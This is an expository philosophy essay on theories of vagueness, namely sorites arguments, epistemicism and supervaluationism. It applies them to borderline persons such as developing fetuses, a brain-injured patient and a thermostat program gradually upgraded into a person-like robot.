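# Theories of vagueness applied to borderline persons and preference-holders

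## Borderline persons and the argument from gradual change

A word is vague when it has borderline cases. Some men who have lost part of their hair are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting the hairs would not settle the matter. "Person" is also vague, and its vagueness matters more because most people think that persons have claims on them that tissue samples, tools and most animals lack. Human beings develop gradually, disease and injury can destroy a mind gradually, and engineers improve machines a little at a time. Each of these processes can pass through stages at which neither "yes" nor "no" seems the right answer when we ask whether a person is there. Theories of vagueness, which go back to the Greek philosopher Eubulides' puzzles about heaps and bald heads, offer rival accounts of why such questions are hard to answer and whether they have answers.

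Dougherty's *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics* opens with a case from the philosopher David Manley. A zygote grows in an artificial incubator from a handful of cells into a child that can survive on its own. At some stage we come to give the growing human a higher moral status than a cat, where moral status means the consideration that others owe a being for its own sake. Yet an observer with a powerful enough microscope would see only cells multiplying and differentiating. It seems absurd that the human comes to matter more than the cat at a particular millisecond, or that individual strands of protein have to bind together before it becomes wrong to save the cat instead. But if no millisecond makes this difference, it seems to follow that the human never comes to matter more than the cat.

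### Persons, preference-holders and borderline cases

"Human being" has two senses that are easy to run together, and Warren (1973), in *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion*, pulled them apart. In the genetic sense it means a member of the species. In the moral sense it means a full member of the moral community, and for this second sense Warren used the word "person". A person, then, is a being with the full moral claims of a normal human adult, whatever its species. To work out what makes something a person, Warren imagined a space traveler who meets beings utterly unlike any on Earth and has to decide whether they are people or a possible source of food. Human chromosomes are no help there. She suggested five traits instead:

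1. consciousness, and in particular the capacity to feel pain;
2. reasoning, meaning a developed capacity to solve new and relatively complex problems;
3. self-motivated activity, relatively free of genetic or direct external control;
4. the capacity to communicate on indefinitely many topics;
5. self-awareness and a concept of oneself.

Warren did not require all five traits. She thought the first two might be enough for personhood, that the first three quite probably are, and that a being with none of the five is certainly not a person. Personhood can therefore be vague in two ways, because each trait comes in degrees and the list does not fix how many a being needs. Dougherty makes the second point about moral responsibility, where someone with some but not all of the relevant capacities may be a borderline case even though no single scale is involved. Chimpanzees have some of Warren's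 traits, since they feel pain and solve new problems, but they don't converse on indefinitely many topics. She called chimpanzees, dolphins and whales highly "personlike" but stopped short of calling them persons.

Machines offer an example of gradual change. Warren thought that citizens of the next century should be prepared to recognize self-aware robots or computers, if anyone built them, as people in the fullest sense. Suppose engineers begin with a program that keeps a building at twenty degrees and improve it through small updates. They add a memory, then a model of the occupants, then plans for the week ahead, and eventually the ability to explain its aims and object when somebody overrides it. Nobody would call the first version a preference-holder, a being whose preferences could count in a decision or a collective choice, but the last version may well be one. Yet no single update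 seems to have turned a setting into a preference. Being a preference-holder is also different from being a person, since a dog that would rather go out than stay in is plausibly a preference-holder, though few people would call it a person.

Philosophers disagree about the clear cases as well as the unclear ones. Warren held that even a fully developed fetus is less personlike than the average fish. She was answering John Noonan, who by her account counted any being with human parents as human from conception. McBrayer's *Foetal Personhood, Vagueness and Abortion* (2007) gives two more examples. Michael Tooley denies that newborns are persons, while Robert Larmer thinks that the potential for human-like consciousness makes even a newly conceived human a full person. The puzzle about gradual change arises for anyone who thinks that the series has a clear non-person at one end and a clear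 person at the other, wherever they put the ends.

Strictly speaking, a borderline case is one to which a word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply even when we know all the underlying facts. Many cases look borderline only because we lack information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy whom nobody can classify as obese or not just by looking. His mother can calculate his body mass index and, if still in doubt, consult a chart of weight for height. He is an *absolute* borderline case only if no possible method of inquiry would settle whether he is obese. The entry lists the question of when a fertilized egg develops into a person among those that involve absolute borderline cases.

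When deciding how to act, it matters a great deal whether a question is uncertain or indeterminate. A question is uncertain when we do not know its answer, and indeterminate when the facts do not settle one. If nobody can tell whether an unresponsive patient with a brain injury feels anything, but a better scanner would show that she does, the question of whether she feels anything is merely uncertain. In another version of the case, her doctors know everything about her brain and her experience. They know that she feels pain and recognizes her daughter's voice, but can't plan, communicate or think of herself as someone with a past. They might still not know whether to call her a person, and it is hard to see what further test would help. That question seems indeterminate. Whether any question really is indeterminate is disputed, since epistemicism, one of the main theories of vagueness,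 treats all borderline cases as cases of ignorance.

### The argument in both directions

A sorites argument (from the Greek for "heap") reasons by many tiny steps, each apparently harmless, from a clear case to an absurd conclusion. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so ten thousand grains are not a heap. McBrayer shows that the development of a human being lends itself to the same treatment, starting from either end. Take a human being, H, and let each step be one second. The backward argument goes:

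1. H is a person at the age of sixteen.
2. If H is a person at a given moment, H was already a person one second earlier.
3. Therefore H was a person at conception.

And the forward argument:

1. H is not a person at conception.
2. If H is not a person at a given moment, H is still not a person one second later.
3. Therefore H is not a person at the age of sixteen.

Many people find the first premise of each argument obvious. The second premise abbreviates about 530 million conditionals, one for each second between conception and a sixteenth birthday. The logic is elementary, since each step infers B from A and "if A then B". The second premise is attractive because nothing of moral interest happens in a second of growth. No parent or doctor could notice an improvement in how H feels, reasons or communicates, and it seems wrong to grant or withhold the full claims of a person because of so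 small a difference.

The two second premises are equivalent in classical logic. To say that a non-person never becomes a person within a second is to say that whoever is a person now was a person a second ago. Write P(t) for "H is a person t seconds after conception", and N for the number of seconds from conception to the sixteenth birthday. Both arguments then involve three claims: P(0) is false; P(N) is true; and for every t, if P(t+1) then P(t). These cannot all be true. The backward argument assumes the second and third and rejects the first, while the forward argument assumes the first and third and rejects the second. So a person who uses the third claim in one direction only has already chosen which of the two clear cases to reject, and the claim itself provides no reason for that choice.

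The problem remains if we stop talking about persons and ask directly what we may do, as Dougherty's version of the argument shows. Its first premise is that it is permissible to terminate a single-cell zygote rather than a cat. Its second is that if this is permissible at one moment of development, it is permissible a millisecond later. Since the zygote develops continuously into a three-year-old, it follows that anyone who has to choose between killing that child and killing a cat may kill the child. This conclusion is at least as bad as the one about persons.

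### Three conclusions

In *Fetal Personhood and the Sorites Paradox* (1998), Lee Kerckhove and Sara Waller locate the problem in the concept of a person. On McBrayer's reconstruction, they argue that a predicate is useful in morality only if it is precise or the sorites can be solved. The thought behind this premise is that a word gives us no guidance about a case if we can prove, by steps we accept, both that it applies and that it doesn't. They hold that "person" is not precise. They also think the sorites has no solution, because they reviewed the recent attempts and found each inadequate. They conclude that "any moral decisions that rest on the concept of personhood will be incoherent", and that the debate about abortion should turn to considerations other than the status of the fetus.

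Kerckhove and Waller argue that tying personhood to a property with sharper edges doesn't solve the problem. Secular Pro-Life's *The Sorites Paradox as it Pertains to Personhood*, a blog post by an opponent of theirs, quotes their argument at length. If the property can be measured physically, it varies along a continuum, and the sorites returns with differences of a single cell or a single degree of brain activity. Viability also shifts with medical technology. If the property can't be measured physically, as with intrinsic dignity, no facts can confirm or refute the claim that a fetus has it, and the claim may reflect little more than moral prejudice. For this last point they draw on Macklin's *Personhood in the Bioethics Literature*, a survey which found that a writer's prior stance on the moral issue is the main determinant of where the writer draws the line.

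In *Why There Are No People*, Peter Unger invents a word, "nacknick", for objects of a certain unusual shape and gives two explicit instructions for its use. Anything that differs only minutely in shape from a nacknick is also a nacknick, and some objects differ so much from nacknicks that they are not nacknicks. Speakers could learn the word and find it useful, but it is inconsistent, because a long enough series of minute differences leads from any nacknick to an object that the second instruction excludes. Like "perfectly square triangle", an inconsistent word applies to nothing. Unger claims that we learned "stone", "tall man" and "person" with the same two instructions built in, though nobody spelled them out.

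Unger applies a sorites argument to people by imagining that someone's cells are removed one at a time. The person consists of many billions of cells or, if persons are souls, stands in some close relation to them. Each cell is removed in whatever way best preserves a person, with any amount of life support. Unger reasons that one cell can't make the difference between a person and no person, so there must still be a person when all that remains is a brain in a vat, then half a brain, then a sixteenth of one, and finally three living cells. But at that point there is plainly no person there, so he concludes that there was never a person to begin with. He argues that the same applies to "entity with a capacity for thought", and if he is right, there are no preference-holders either.

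The usual reply is that the cells pass through a borderline zone, which Unger tries to rule out. He considers the statement that "person" neither definitely applies to a thing nor definitely fails to apply to it. If this is compatible with the plain truth that the word either applies or does not, it describes no third kind of case. If it is incompatible with that truth, it is false. Much of the theory of vagueness amounts to a reply to this dilemma. A quicker objection is that Unger's conclusion defeats itself, since if there are no people, nobody has argued for it. Unger accepts the paradox but denies that it lets us escape the conclusion. He imagines a society that explicitly teaches its children the two inconsistent rules for "person" in school. A critic there who pointed out the inconsistency would be right about the language, despite having to use the defective words to do so. This reply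 doesn't make the conclusion believable, but it shows that calling the conclusion unbelievable doesn't identify what, if anything, is wrong with the argument. Grim, in *Taking Sorites Arguments Seriously*, raises a different worry, about the hidden drawbacks of accepting such arguments.

Opponents of abortion and of embryo research draw the second conclusion, that personhood must begin at conception because no later line is principled. Everyone agrees, they argue, that the sixteen-year-old is a person. Each proposed starting point after conception, whether quickening, viability, consciousness or birth, either falls somewhere within a gradual process or depends on something irrelevant to what the fetus is, such as the quality of the nearest hospital. Conception, on this view, is different in kind because it creates a new organism with a full human genetic code, which a being either has or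 lacks. If full moral claims need a starting point, and a being's claims should not depend on an arbitrary choice, conception is the only candidate left.

The sorites supports the case for personhood at conception less than its users tend to suppose, because the step principle does not stop at conception. Fertilization takes hours, and the same reasoning, applied millisecond by millisecond, extends personhood back to the separate sperm and egg. The claim that a person must have a complete human genome, or a human nature, would stop the regress, but that claim requires its own defence. Secular Pro-Life recognizes this in its post, where it condemns the popular tactic of asking "what about the day before birth, and the day before that?" as a fallacy and grounds personhood in a human nature that does not come in degrees. But a property with a sharp boundary need not be the morally relevant one.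 Warren's distinction between the genetic and moral senses of "human" applies here. She objected that Noonan showed that fetuses are genetically human but gave no argument that whatever is genetically human is also morally human. Larmer and others have offered such arguments, which have to stand on their own merits. Prijić-Samaržija (2004), in *Embryo Experimentation and Sorites Paradoxes*, treats the most common arguments against embryo research for drawing the line at fertilization as sorites paradoxes themselves.

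Someone might draw a third conclusion from gradual change, that the difference between persons and non-persons is unreal. This idea is more plausible than it first appears. We treat persons and non-persons as different in kind, and a difference in kind ought to correspond to some break in the facts. However closely we look, we find only differences of degree, so we must have imposed the division between beings with full claims and those without, for convenience or out of prejudice. One can then give the zygote every claim the adult has, or reduce the adult's claims to the zygote's. Macklin's finding about value stances gives this argument some support, since one might expect that a real boundary would not vary with the politics of the person looking for it.

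### The line-drawing fallacy

As it stands, the third conclusion rests on a mistake that logic textbooks have long warned against. LibreTexts' *Drawing the Line*, a chapter by Jason Southworth and Chris Swoyer, calls it the line-drawing fallacy, which is to argue that there is no real difference between Xs and Ys because nobody can draw a definite line between them. Two in the afternoon is day and two in the morning is night, even though no precise moment separates day from night. Southworth and Swoyer apply the point to a one-day-old fetus and a nine-month-old one, which differ greatly however gradually the first becomes the second. They add that the lack of a uniquely correct line does not make every line equally good. A line that counts one in the afternoon as night, for example, is wrong.

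An older name for the mistake is the argument of the beard. Walton's *The Argument of the Beard* (1996) traces the name in logic textbooks back to Robert Thouless, who in 1930 described how a debater can get an opponent to admit that one hair on the chin is not a beard, nor two, nor three, and then ridicule the suggestion that the thirtieth hair makes one. Thouless thought that nobody would be fooled about beards, but that people are constantly fooled this way where their emotions are involved. His example was a debater who wants to abolish the distinction between workers and capitalists and asks whether a working man with 25 pounds in the bank is a capitalist. The underlying inference, in a form Walton takes from another textbook, is that a large difference of degree is not large because it consists of many small ones. Stated this plainly, the inference is implausible, since half a billion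 small changes can add up to a very large one. Between conception and age sixteen, they turn a being with none of Warren's five traits into one with all of them.

Walton adds that a request for precision is often fair. A critic who asks what you mean by a key term may be helping the discussion. The request becomes a trick when no answer could satisfy the critic, who calls the term vague until you define it and then calls the definition arbitrary.

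Kerckhove and Waller do not say that zygotes and adolescents are alike, so they don't commit the fallacy in its crude form. Their inference goes from the lack of a sharp line to the lack of a usable moral concept, and McBrayer's reply is to point at moral concepts that we use all the time and that have no sharp lines either:

- *Abuse.* If some number of cruel remarks to a child is not verbal abuse, one more remark does not make it so. By repetition, no quantity of cruelty ever amounts to abuse.
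- *Competence.* If a person at a certain level of mental development is competent to make a decision, so is a person just slightly below that level. By repetition, everyone is competent, infants included.
- *Reckless driving.* If some speed is safe, so is a speed one mile an hour faster. By repetition, nobody can drive recklessly.

No one proposes to give up words like "abuse". The word has long picked out wrong conduct reliably in the clear cases, without an agreed solution to the sorites. Since Kerckhove and Waller's first premise is a generalization about all morally useful predicates, one such word is enough to refute it. McBrayer also rejects their attempt to limit the argument's consequences. They allow that there are still tables and books, because we can define those by stipulation without ethical worries. But if a sorites makes a concept incoherent, it does so whether or not anything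 moral is at stake, so their view implies that nothing is red, tall or slow.

McBrayer's counterexamples work against anyone who would keep "abuse" and discard "person", but not against Unger, who would discard both. Unger never denied that such words are useful, and he offered "nacknick" as an example of a useful word that is true of nothing. The counterexamples also don't settle the cases in the middle. We can know that a broken arm is abuse and a raised eyebrow isn't, and still not know whether a doubtful punishment is. A legislature can choose a number, as it does with speed limits, without having discovered where recklessness begins.

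Setting the fallacy aside still leaves the original inconsistency among three claims: H is not a person at conception, H is a person at sixteen, and no single second makes the difference. Most people will want to keep the first two, and they have good reason to suspect the third, which is the general step premise of a sorites argument. The logician George Boolos observed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that such premises have plainly ludicrous consequences. Here the premise implies that if H is a person at sixteen, then H was a person at conception, which anyone who accepts the first two claims knows to be false. But in classical logic, rejecting the premise means accepting that there is a second at which H is not a person and after which H is, and this is what seemed absurd in the incubator case.

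Adding a third category, "borderline", between "person" and "non-person" does not help much either. The series would then have two boundaries instead of one, and a critic can ask at which second H stops being a clear non-person and becomes a borderline case. The same question arises however many categories are added.

To answer the sorites argument, we must say which step fails and why. Unger puts this demand in its harshest form when he remarks that anyone who rejects his argument about stones must believe in a stone of billions of atoms whose continued existence depends on every one of them. Epistemicism, supervaluationism and degree theories each give a different account of the fault. Whichever account we accept, we must also explain why the faulty step looked as harmless as the others.

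## Epistemicism: a sharp boundary that nobody can know

Epistemicists accept the consequence that seemed absurd in the incubator case, that there is a last second at which H is not a person and that one second later H is a person. Exactly one of the half billion conditionals in the forward argument is then false, the one that spans this boundary. They think "bald" and "heap" have such boundaries too, and that a case is borderline because we can't find out which side it falls on. The best-known defences, Timothy Williamson's *Vagueness* (1994) and Roy Sorensen's *Vagueness and Contradiction* (2001), explain our ignorance of the boundary differently.

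Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, likens the usual picture of vagueness to a blurred shadow, where the region at the edge really is neither in shadow nor out of it. Epistemicists think the shadow has a sharp edge that looks blurred only because of the limits of our eyesight.

### The case from logic

The main argument for epistemicism is that it keeps classical logic, in which H either is or is not a person at a given moment. Suppose that in the middle of the series the sentence "H is a person" is neither true nor false. The sentence is true if H is a person and false if H is not, so H would be neither a person nor a non-person, which is a contradiction. Anyone who wants a third option has to give up either classical logic or this account of truth. *Shifty Semantics and Slippery Slopes* (Domosławski 2022) explains that epistemicists refuse to revise classical logic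 because mathematicians rely on it with great success, and they consider a puzzle about heaps a poor reason to change it.

Many philosophers grant that a sharp boundary is logically possible but think it would be a miracle if our loose talk had fixed one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson answers that speakers don't have to choose a boundary, because a statement is false if nothing makes it true. The boundary for "person" then lies wherever the facts about H, together with our use of the word, are first enough to make "H is a person" true. This leaves open what counts as enough, and Williamson concedes that there is no algorithm for calculating what a word means from how people use it.

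### Why nobody can know where it is

Williamson's explanation of our ignorance, which Domosławski sets out in detail, comes down to six steps:

1. What "person" means depends on how a whole community uses the word, including which beings millions of speakers call persons and where they hesitate.
2. That pattern of use could easily have been slightly different.
3. A slightly different pattern would have put the boundary in a slightly different place.
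4. Nobody would have noticed, so people would have gone on making the same judgments in the same words.
5. A true judgment about a case near the boundary could therefore easily have been false.
6. A belief that could easily have been false is right by luck, and so it is not knowledge.

Suppose engineers turn the building-control program described earlier into a robot with all five of Warren's traits over 999 updates. Version 1 is clearly not a person, and version 1,000 clearly is. Suppose version 612 is the first person in the series. This number is invented, and if Williamson is right, nobody could know the real one. The only false step is then "if version 611 is not a person, neither is version 612". Suppose also that small differences in how people talk could easily have put the boundary anywhere from version 602 to version 622.

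Suppose an engineer correctly judges that version 615 is a person. If a few thousand people had used the word "person" a little more sparingly, the boundary might have been at version 618. She would still have used the same sentence about the same machine, but it would have been false. So she doesn't know that version 615 is a person. Her colleague who says the same of version 700 does know it, because no change in usage that could easily have happened would have made that sentence false. The borderline cases are versions 602 to 621, where a small change in usage could turn a true verdict into a false one.

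The example also shows why the false step looks as plausible as the others. Someone who spread her confidence evenly over the 21 candidate boundaries would give each a chance of about one in twenty. Each step would then seem at least 95 percent likely to be sound, although one of them must be false. Accepting the sorites argument means treating each small chance of error as zero, which leads to a contradiction by the end of the series.

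Some philosophers find even these small probabilities absurd. Hartry Field denies that a rational man can fear that he has just passed the threshold of being old. An epistemicist can answer with a bet, as the Stanford entry suggests. If you bet against each candidate for the threshold in turn, you must lose one of the bets, since otherwise the robot would never have become a person. You then owe money to whoever took your bets, even if neither of you can say which one you lost.

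The engineer also cannot find out where the borderline cases begin. Whether version 602 is borderline depends on which changes in use are easily possible, and that is no easier to determine than the boundary itself. Vagueness about which cases are borderline is called higher-order vagueness. Williamson (1997), in *Précis of 'Vagueness'*, counts it in the theory's favour that its explanation predicts this kind of vagueness. He can say that the edges of the borderline zone are also sharp and hidden.

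The weakest point in the explanation is probably the move from step 5 to step 6. If people had used "person" differently, version 615 would have been exactly the same machine, with the same abilities. The engineer's sentence could easily have been false, but it is less clear that her actual belief could have been. Magidor and Kearns, in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, argue that knowledge doesn't require protection from this kind of error, and they describe cases in which someone knows something even though a shift in meaning could easily have made the same words false. They remain open to sharp boundaries but think that our ignorance needs a different explanation. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, disputes step 3 instead, because moral words seem to keep their reference when their use shifts a little.

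Sorensen's explanation doesn't depend on how a community uses its words. He holds that a borderline statement is true or false but that nothing in the world makes it so, and that inquiry fails because there is nothing to find. This is an advantage in explaining vague thought that doesn't depend on a public language. A dog, for example, may have a vague concept of food, though no pattern of use among dogs fixes the concept's boundary. But it is hard to understand how a statement can be true if nothing makes it true, and Williamson (2007) criticized the proposal while defending his own.

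### Could a better-informed reasoner find the boundary?

Williamson's explanation appeals to human limits, so it doesn't imply that the boundary is hidden from every possible mind. He allows that our borderline cases might not be borderline for creatures with far greater cognitive powers. Hawthorne (2022), in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, says such a creature would have to know the microphysical facts in enormous detail, including facts about speakers' surroundings as well as their speech, and how the reference of words depends on all this. A thorough survey of how people use "person" would not be enough. If the creature had proved reliable on questions we can check, we could take its word that version 615 is a person.

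The brain-injured patient's case seemed indeterminate because her doctors already know everything about her brain and her experience, so no further test would help. But Williamson would say that she either is a person or isn't, and that the doctors can't work out which from what they know. Williamson (1996), in *What makes it a heap?*, traces much of the resistance to epistemicism to the assumption that all truths must be accessible from the truths in some favoured language. Without that assumption, the failure of every test doesn't show that there is no fact about whether she is a person.

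Omniscient speakers also appear in an argument that the boundary exists. Suppose several cooperative ones watch the program improve, each instructed to say "yes" if and only if the current version is a person. Since they know the same facts and follow the same instruction, it seems that at any given version either all of them will say "yes" or none will. They would then all start saying "yes" at the same version, which looks like the hidden boundary. But if it is indeterminate whether version 615 is a person, it is also indeterminate whether a speaker who says "yes" to it has obeyed the instruction, so even omniscient, cooperative speakers might answer differently. The thought experiment therefore helps mainly those who already believe that there is a fact for the speakers to report.

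Adam Sennet argues against Williamson with a puzzle about omniscient speakers, which Domosławski discusses at length. An omniscient speaker could keep a word's meaning from shifting, for instance by noticing every change in how other people use it and adjusting her own use to compensate. If she did this for "person", the boundary would stay at version 612 whatever small changes the rest of us made. The word would still seem just as vague to us, and if it really would be vague, vagueness can't consist in ignorance caused by shifting meanings.

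### Pruss's argument from obligation

The arguments so far would apply equally to "heap". In a 2021 blog post, the philosopher Alexander Pruss offered an argument that applies to persons in particular. He assumes that moral obligation overrides every other normative consideration, such as convenience or etiquette. Suppose that "obligatory" were vague in the way supervaluationists propose, with many precisifications, or acceptable ways of making it precise. Each precisification would have to pick out something that overrides everything else, including what the other precisifications pick out. Only one thing can do that, so "obligatory" has only one acceptable precisification. Pruss dismisses the alternative of changing the logic and concludes that any vagueness about obligation is mere ignorance.

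We owe persons a kind of respect that we don't owe other things, so if it were indeterminate whether version 615 is a person, it would be indeterminate whether we owe it that respect. By the first part of the argument, that is impossible, so personhood must have a sharp boundary. Pruss notes that the same reasoning applies to many other words. If I promise to become bald and still have a little hair, I am obliged to remove some if and only if I am not yet bald, so "bald" must have a sharp boundary too.

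A supervaluationist can reply that "overrides" is vague along with "obligatory". Whenever we make one word sharp, we make the other sharp to match, so "obligation overrides everything else" always comes out true. Pruss thinks this reply betrays the bold idea that morality comes first, but not everyone will share that intuition. The step from obligation to personhood also needs support. We may be plainly obliged to treat borderline persons with respect precisely because they are borderline, in which case the obligation is determinate though the personhood is not. Finally, the promise about baldness would rule out indeterminacy almost everywhere, and a reader who finds that incredible has a reason to doubt the first premise.

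### Moral reasons that nobody can know

If the boundary of "person" is sharp and unknowable, some moral truths are unknowable too, which several philosophers think is impossible. Dougherty (2013), in *Vague Value*, imagines that you have promised to be on time for an appointment and asks how many cents you must spend on a taxi. An epistemicist may say that there is an exact minimum. Dougherty objects that moral facts have to be able to guide action, and that nobody could act on an unknowable minimum.

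People can act on beliefs that aren't knowledge, however, and Constantinescu, in *Moral Vagueness* (2014), puts the objection in terms of justification instead. In his example a therapist, Abe, has promised the weekend to his family but goes to help a patient in crisis. Staying for an hour is clearly permissible and staying for eight clearly isn't. If the boundary falls at exactly four hours, or 1.44 × 10¹³ nanoseconds, Abe has a moral reason to leave by that nanosecond, but nothing he could know would justify him in thinking so. Constantinescu holds that a person must be able to come to know a reason for them to act, if their powers of reasoning were as good as possible. He thinks the idea of a reason that could never be anyone's reason is close to empty.

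Hawthorne replies that the critics are really objecting to classical logic. He borrows Schoenfield's example of a father, Darryl, who is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park and may look away for one second but not for five minutes. By the rules of classical logic, there is some number of seconds for which Darryl may look away, although he may not look away for one second more. Nobody is in a position to know that number, so there is a moral truth that nobody is in a position to know. The proof does not assume epistemicism. The same reasoning shows that there is a first version of the program that we must not casually delete, and that nobody is in a position to know which version it is. Anyone who insists that moral truths are knowable has to say which rule of inference fails. Wright belongs to a tradition that gives up classical logic, but Hawthorne complains that Dougherty and Constantinescu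 offer no replacement for it.

An unknowable truth can also bear on what we do. Darryl can know there is a serious chance that thirty seconds is too long and look up sooner for that reason, as one takes precautions against any other risk. Hawthorne does see little point in deliberating for hours over a case one knows to be borderline, since one won't find the answer. Constantinescu mentions another reply open to the epistemicist. A perfect reasoner might have perfect moral discernment and know, among other things, exactly when a fetus becomes a person. The hidden facts would then meet his condition on reasons, but our reasons would be tied to abilities that no human being has.

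### How much one moment can matter

Constantinescu calls this perfect reasoner Mia and uses her to raise a different objection. Mia praises Abe if he leaves one nanosecond before the boundary and blames him if he leaves just after it. That seems unjust, because the two actions are almost identical. Constantinescu proposes a general principle that things that differ greatly in their moral properties must also differ greatly in the natural properties on which the moral ones depend. Becoming a person in a single update would violate this principle.

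The principle is doubtful as a general claim about properties. Hawthorne points out that fifty perfectly flat tabletops and fifty with imperceptible dents differ hardly at all in how their matter is arranged, yet every table in the first group has a property, perfect flatness, that every table in the second lacks. A sensible judge also wouldn't highly praise someone who, like Abe, only just acts permissibly, because for all Abe knew, he was already doing wrong.

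Hawthorne then asks whether moral importance drops suddenly at the boundary or changes smoothly across it. He imagines someone who has always wanted a fantastic kitchen and improves an ordinary one over many years. At some point a little extra sparkle makes it fantastic. It would be silly to say that the owner's pride should leap at that moment, even though a fantastic kitchen was what they wanted. Hawthorne is inclined to treat many moral boundaries the same way, although he doesn't consider the sudden-drop view refuted.

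Applied to persons, this removes much of the absurdity from the incubator case. Version 612 is a person and version 611 is not, but what we owe them may be almost the same. The drawback is that the line between persons and non-persons matters less than most people suppose, since a being just short of it would have claims nearly as strong as those of a being just past it. Someone who wants full moral claims to arrive all at once has to accept that a single unnoticed update can give a being those claims.

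## Supervaluationism: many acceptable ways to draw the boundary

Supervaluationists think that our use of "person" allows several boundaries, because we have never had to choose between them, whereas epistemicists think that it picks out exactly one. *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine 1975), the classic statement of supervaluationism, describes vagueness as a deficiency of meaning and illustrates it with an invented word. Suppose we stipulate that a number is "nice" if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13. We said nothing about 13, 14 or 15, so the meaning of "nice" doesn't settle whether 14 is nice, and learning more about 14 wouldn't settle it either.

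Nobody introduced "person" by stipulation, but whatever gives the word its meaning may also fail to settle exactly where its boundary lies. In *Vague so untrue*, Braun and Sider consider how speakers use a word, how natural the candidate properties are, and how speakers are causally related to them. They hold that such facts do not single out one property for "red" to express.

### Three precisifications

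Suppose that a human being develops through 100 stages, from a fertilized egg at stage 1 to a healthy adult at stage 100. Suppose also that "person" has just three acceptable precisifications, on which personhood begins at stages 40, 50 and 60 respectively. A realistic model would have far more precisifications. A sentence is determinately true if it is true on all three, determinately false if it is false on all three, and indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others.

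| Sentence | First person at 40 | First person at 50 | First person at 60 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 30 is a person | false | false | false | determinately false |
| Stage 45 is a person | true | false | false | indeterminate |
| Stage 55 is a person | true | true | false | indeterminate |
| Stage 70 is a person | true | true | true | determinately true |
| Stage 45 is a person or is not | true | true | true | determinately true |
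| If stage 45 is a person, so is stage 55 | true | true | true | determinately true |
| Stage 50 is the first person | false | true | false | indeterminate |
| Some stage is the first person | true | true | true | determinately true |

Classical logic holds within each column, so every classical theorem is determinately true. "Stage 45 is a person or is not" is true in the first column because stage 45 counts as a person there, and true in the other two because it doesn't. Fine calls the principle behind this "non-pedantry", by which a sentence is true if its truth doesn't depend on what one means. He compares vagueness to ambiguity. If John has gone to the river to fish, "John went to the bank" is true on one reading and false on the other. But we can agree that John either went to the bank or didn't without asking which kind of bank the speaker meant.

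"If stage 45 is a person, so is stage 55" is determinately true, although both of its parts are indeterminate. Stage 55 is more developed, so no acceptable precisification includes stage 45 and leaves out stage 55. Fine calls this kind of logical relation among borderline cases a penumbral connection. Some penumbral connections hold between different words. For example, if killing stage 45 would be murder, then stage 45 is a person, so anyone who makes "person" precise has to adjust "murder" to match.

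Fine uses these connections to argue against treating "indeterminate" as a third truth value. On that approach, the values of two sentences should determine the value of their conjunction. "Stage 45 is a person and stage 55 is not" and "stage 55 is a person and stage 45 is not" each join two indeterminate sentences. The first is false on every precisification, but the second is true on any precisification that makes stage 50 the first stage that is a person. A rule that uses only the values of the parts would have to give both conjunctions the same value. Fine thinks the same problem affects theories that give sentences degrees of truth between 0 and 1.

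### A first person at no particular stage

The sorites argument needs the general premise that if a stage is not a person, neither is the next. This premise is determinately false because it fails on every precisification, at the step from 39 to 40, from 49 to 50, or from 59 to 60. But no single step is determinately false, because each of these three is true on the other two precisifications. With a thousand precisifications, each with its own boundary, every step would be true on at least 999. This explains why each step looks harmless on its own, although the steps can't all be true together.

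The main objection concerns the last row of the table, where "Some stage is the first person" is determinately true although no stage is determinately the first. Normally, a particular instance makes a claim of this form true. If one of the guests stole the spoons, a particular guest did it, even if the host never finds out who. *Lewis on Williamson* (Nolan 2018) recounts Williamson's objection that supervaluationists end up asserting the very claim that most people find incredible. The claim is no easier to believe when they can't name the stage, even in principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related worry about honesty, because a supervaluationist asserts that there is a threshold and then, when pressed, explains that there isn't really one.

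Fine replies that the existence of a first stage doesn't make the word precise, any more than the truth of "Herbert is bald or not bald" makes Herbert a clear case. The sentence is true only because every acceptable way of using "person" has a first stage somewhere, and that stage differs from one precisification to the next. People who deny that one millisecond turns the growing human in the incubator into a person may mean that no millisecond *determinately* does so, and supervaluationists agree. But supervaluationists must then read an unspoken "determinately" into much of what people say about gradual change, which is a drawback of the view, though a smaller one than accepting a hidden boundary.

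David Lewis went further in a 1999 letter to Williamson, which Nolan discusses. Lewis thought we may assert whatever is close enough to determinately true. If there are many precisifications, we may then deny of each stage in turn that it is the first person and still assert that some stage is. Those assertions are jointly inconsistent, which didn't seem to trouble Lewis.

Fine has since changed his mind about borderline cases. According to the Stanford entry, his 2020 work treats indeterminacy as a feature of a range of cases, never of a single case. Someone who goes through the 100 stages in order must suspend judgment somewhere, but not at any particular stage. Fine now rejects the conjunction "stage 1 is a person or is not, and stage 2 is a person or is not, and so on to stage 100", because it implies a sharp cut-off.

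### What makes a precisification acceptable

According to Roberts (2013), in *Supervaluationism Without Gaps*, an acceptable precisification includes every clear case, excludes every clear non-case, and never includes one thing while excluding another that clearly fits the word better. For "person", it has to include healthy adults and exclude tissue samples and thermostats. A rule that requires all five of Warren's traits and a rule that requires only consciousness and reasoning might both qualify. Fine holds that the ways we could make a word more precise are already part of its meaning, so anyone who understands the word has some grasp of them. Making a word precise also differs from merely changing its meaning, because whatever was true before stays true.

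These conditions presuppose agreement about the clear cases. Larmer and Tooley are both competent English speakers, but they disagree even about whether newborns are persons. McBrayer points out that if, at every stage of development, a fetus counts as a person under one acceptable precisification but not under another, its status is indeterminate throughout pregnancy. The dispute about abortion then becomes a dispute about which precisifications are acceptable.

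Moral argument might narrow the range. Suppose someone shows that a being without feeling can't have the full claims of a person, and that feeling begins at stage 50. Since a person just is a being with full moral claims, a precisification that starts at stage 40 is no longer acceptable, and stage 45 is determinately not a person. But people who had never heard the argument, or who rejected it, didn't misunderstand the word. One might say that the argument gives us a reason to start using "person" more strictly, rather than revealing what the word meant all along. The Stanford entry reports a similar distinction that Asgeirsson draws in law. A judge can't tell any better than the rest of us whether a borderline case is drunk driving, but someone who knows what the legislature intended may be better at telling whether it should count as drunk driving.

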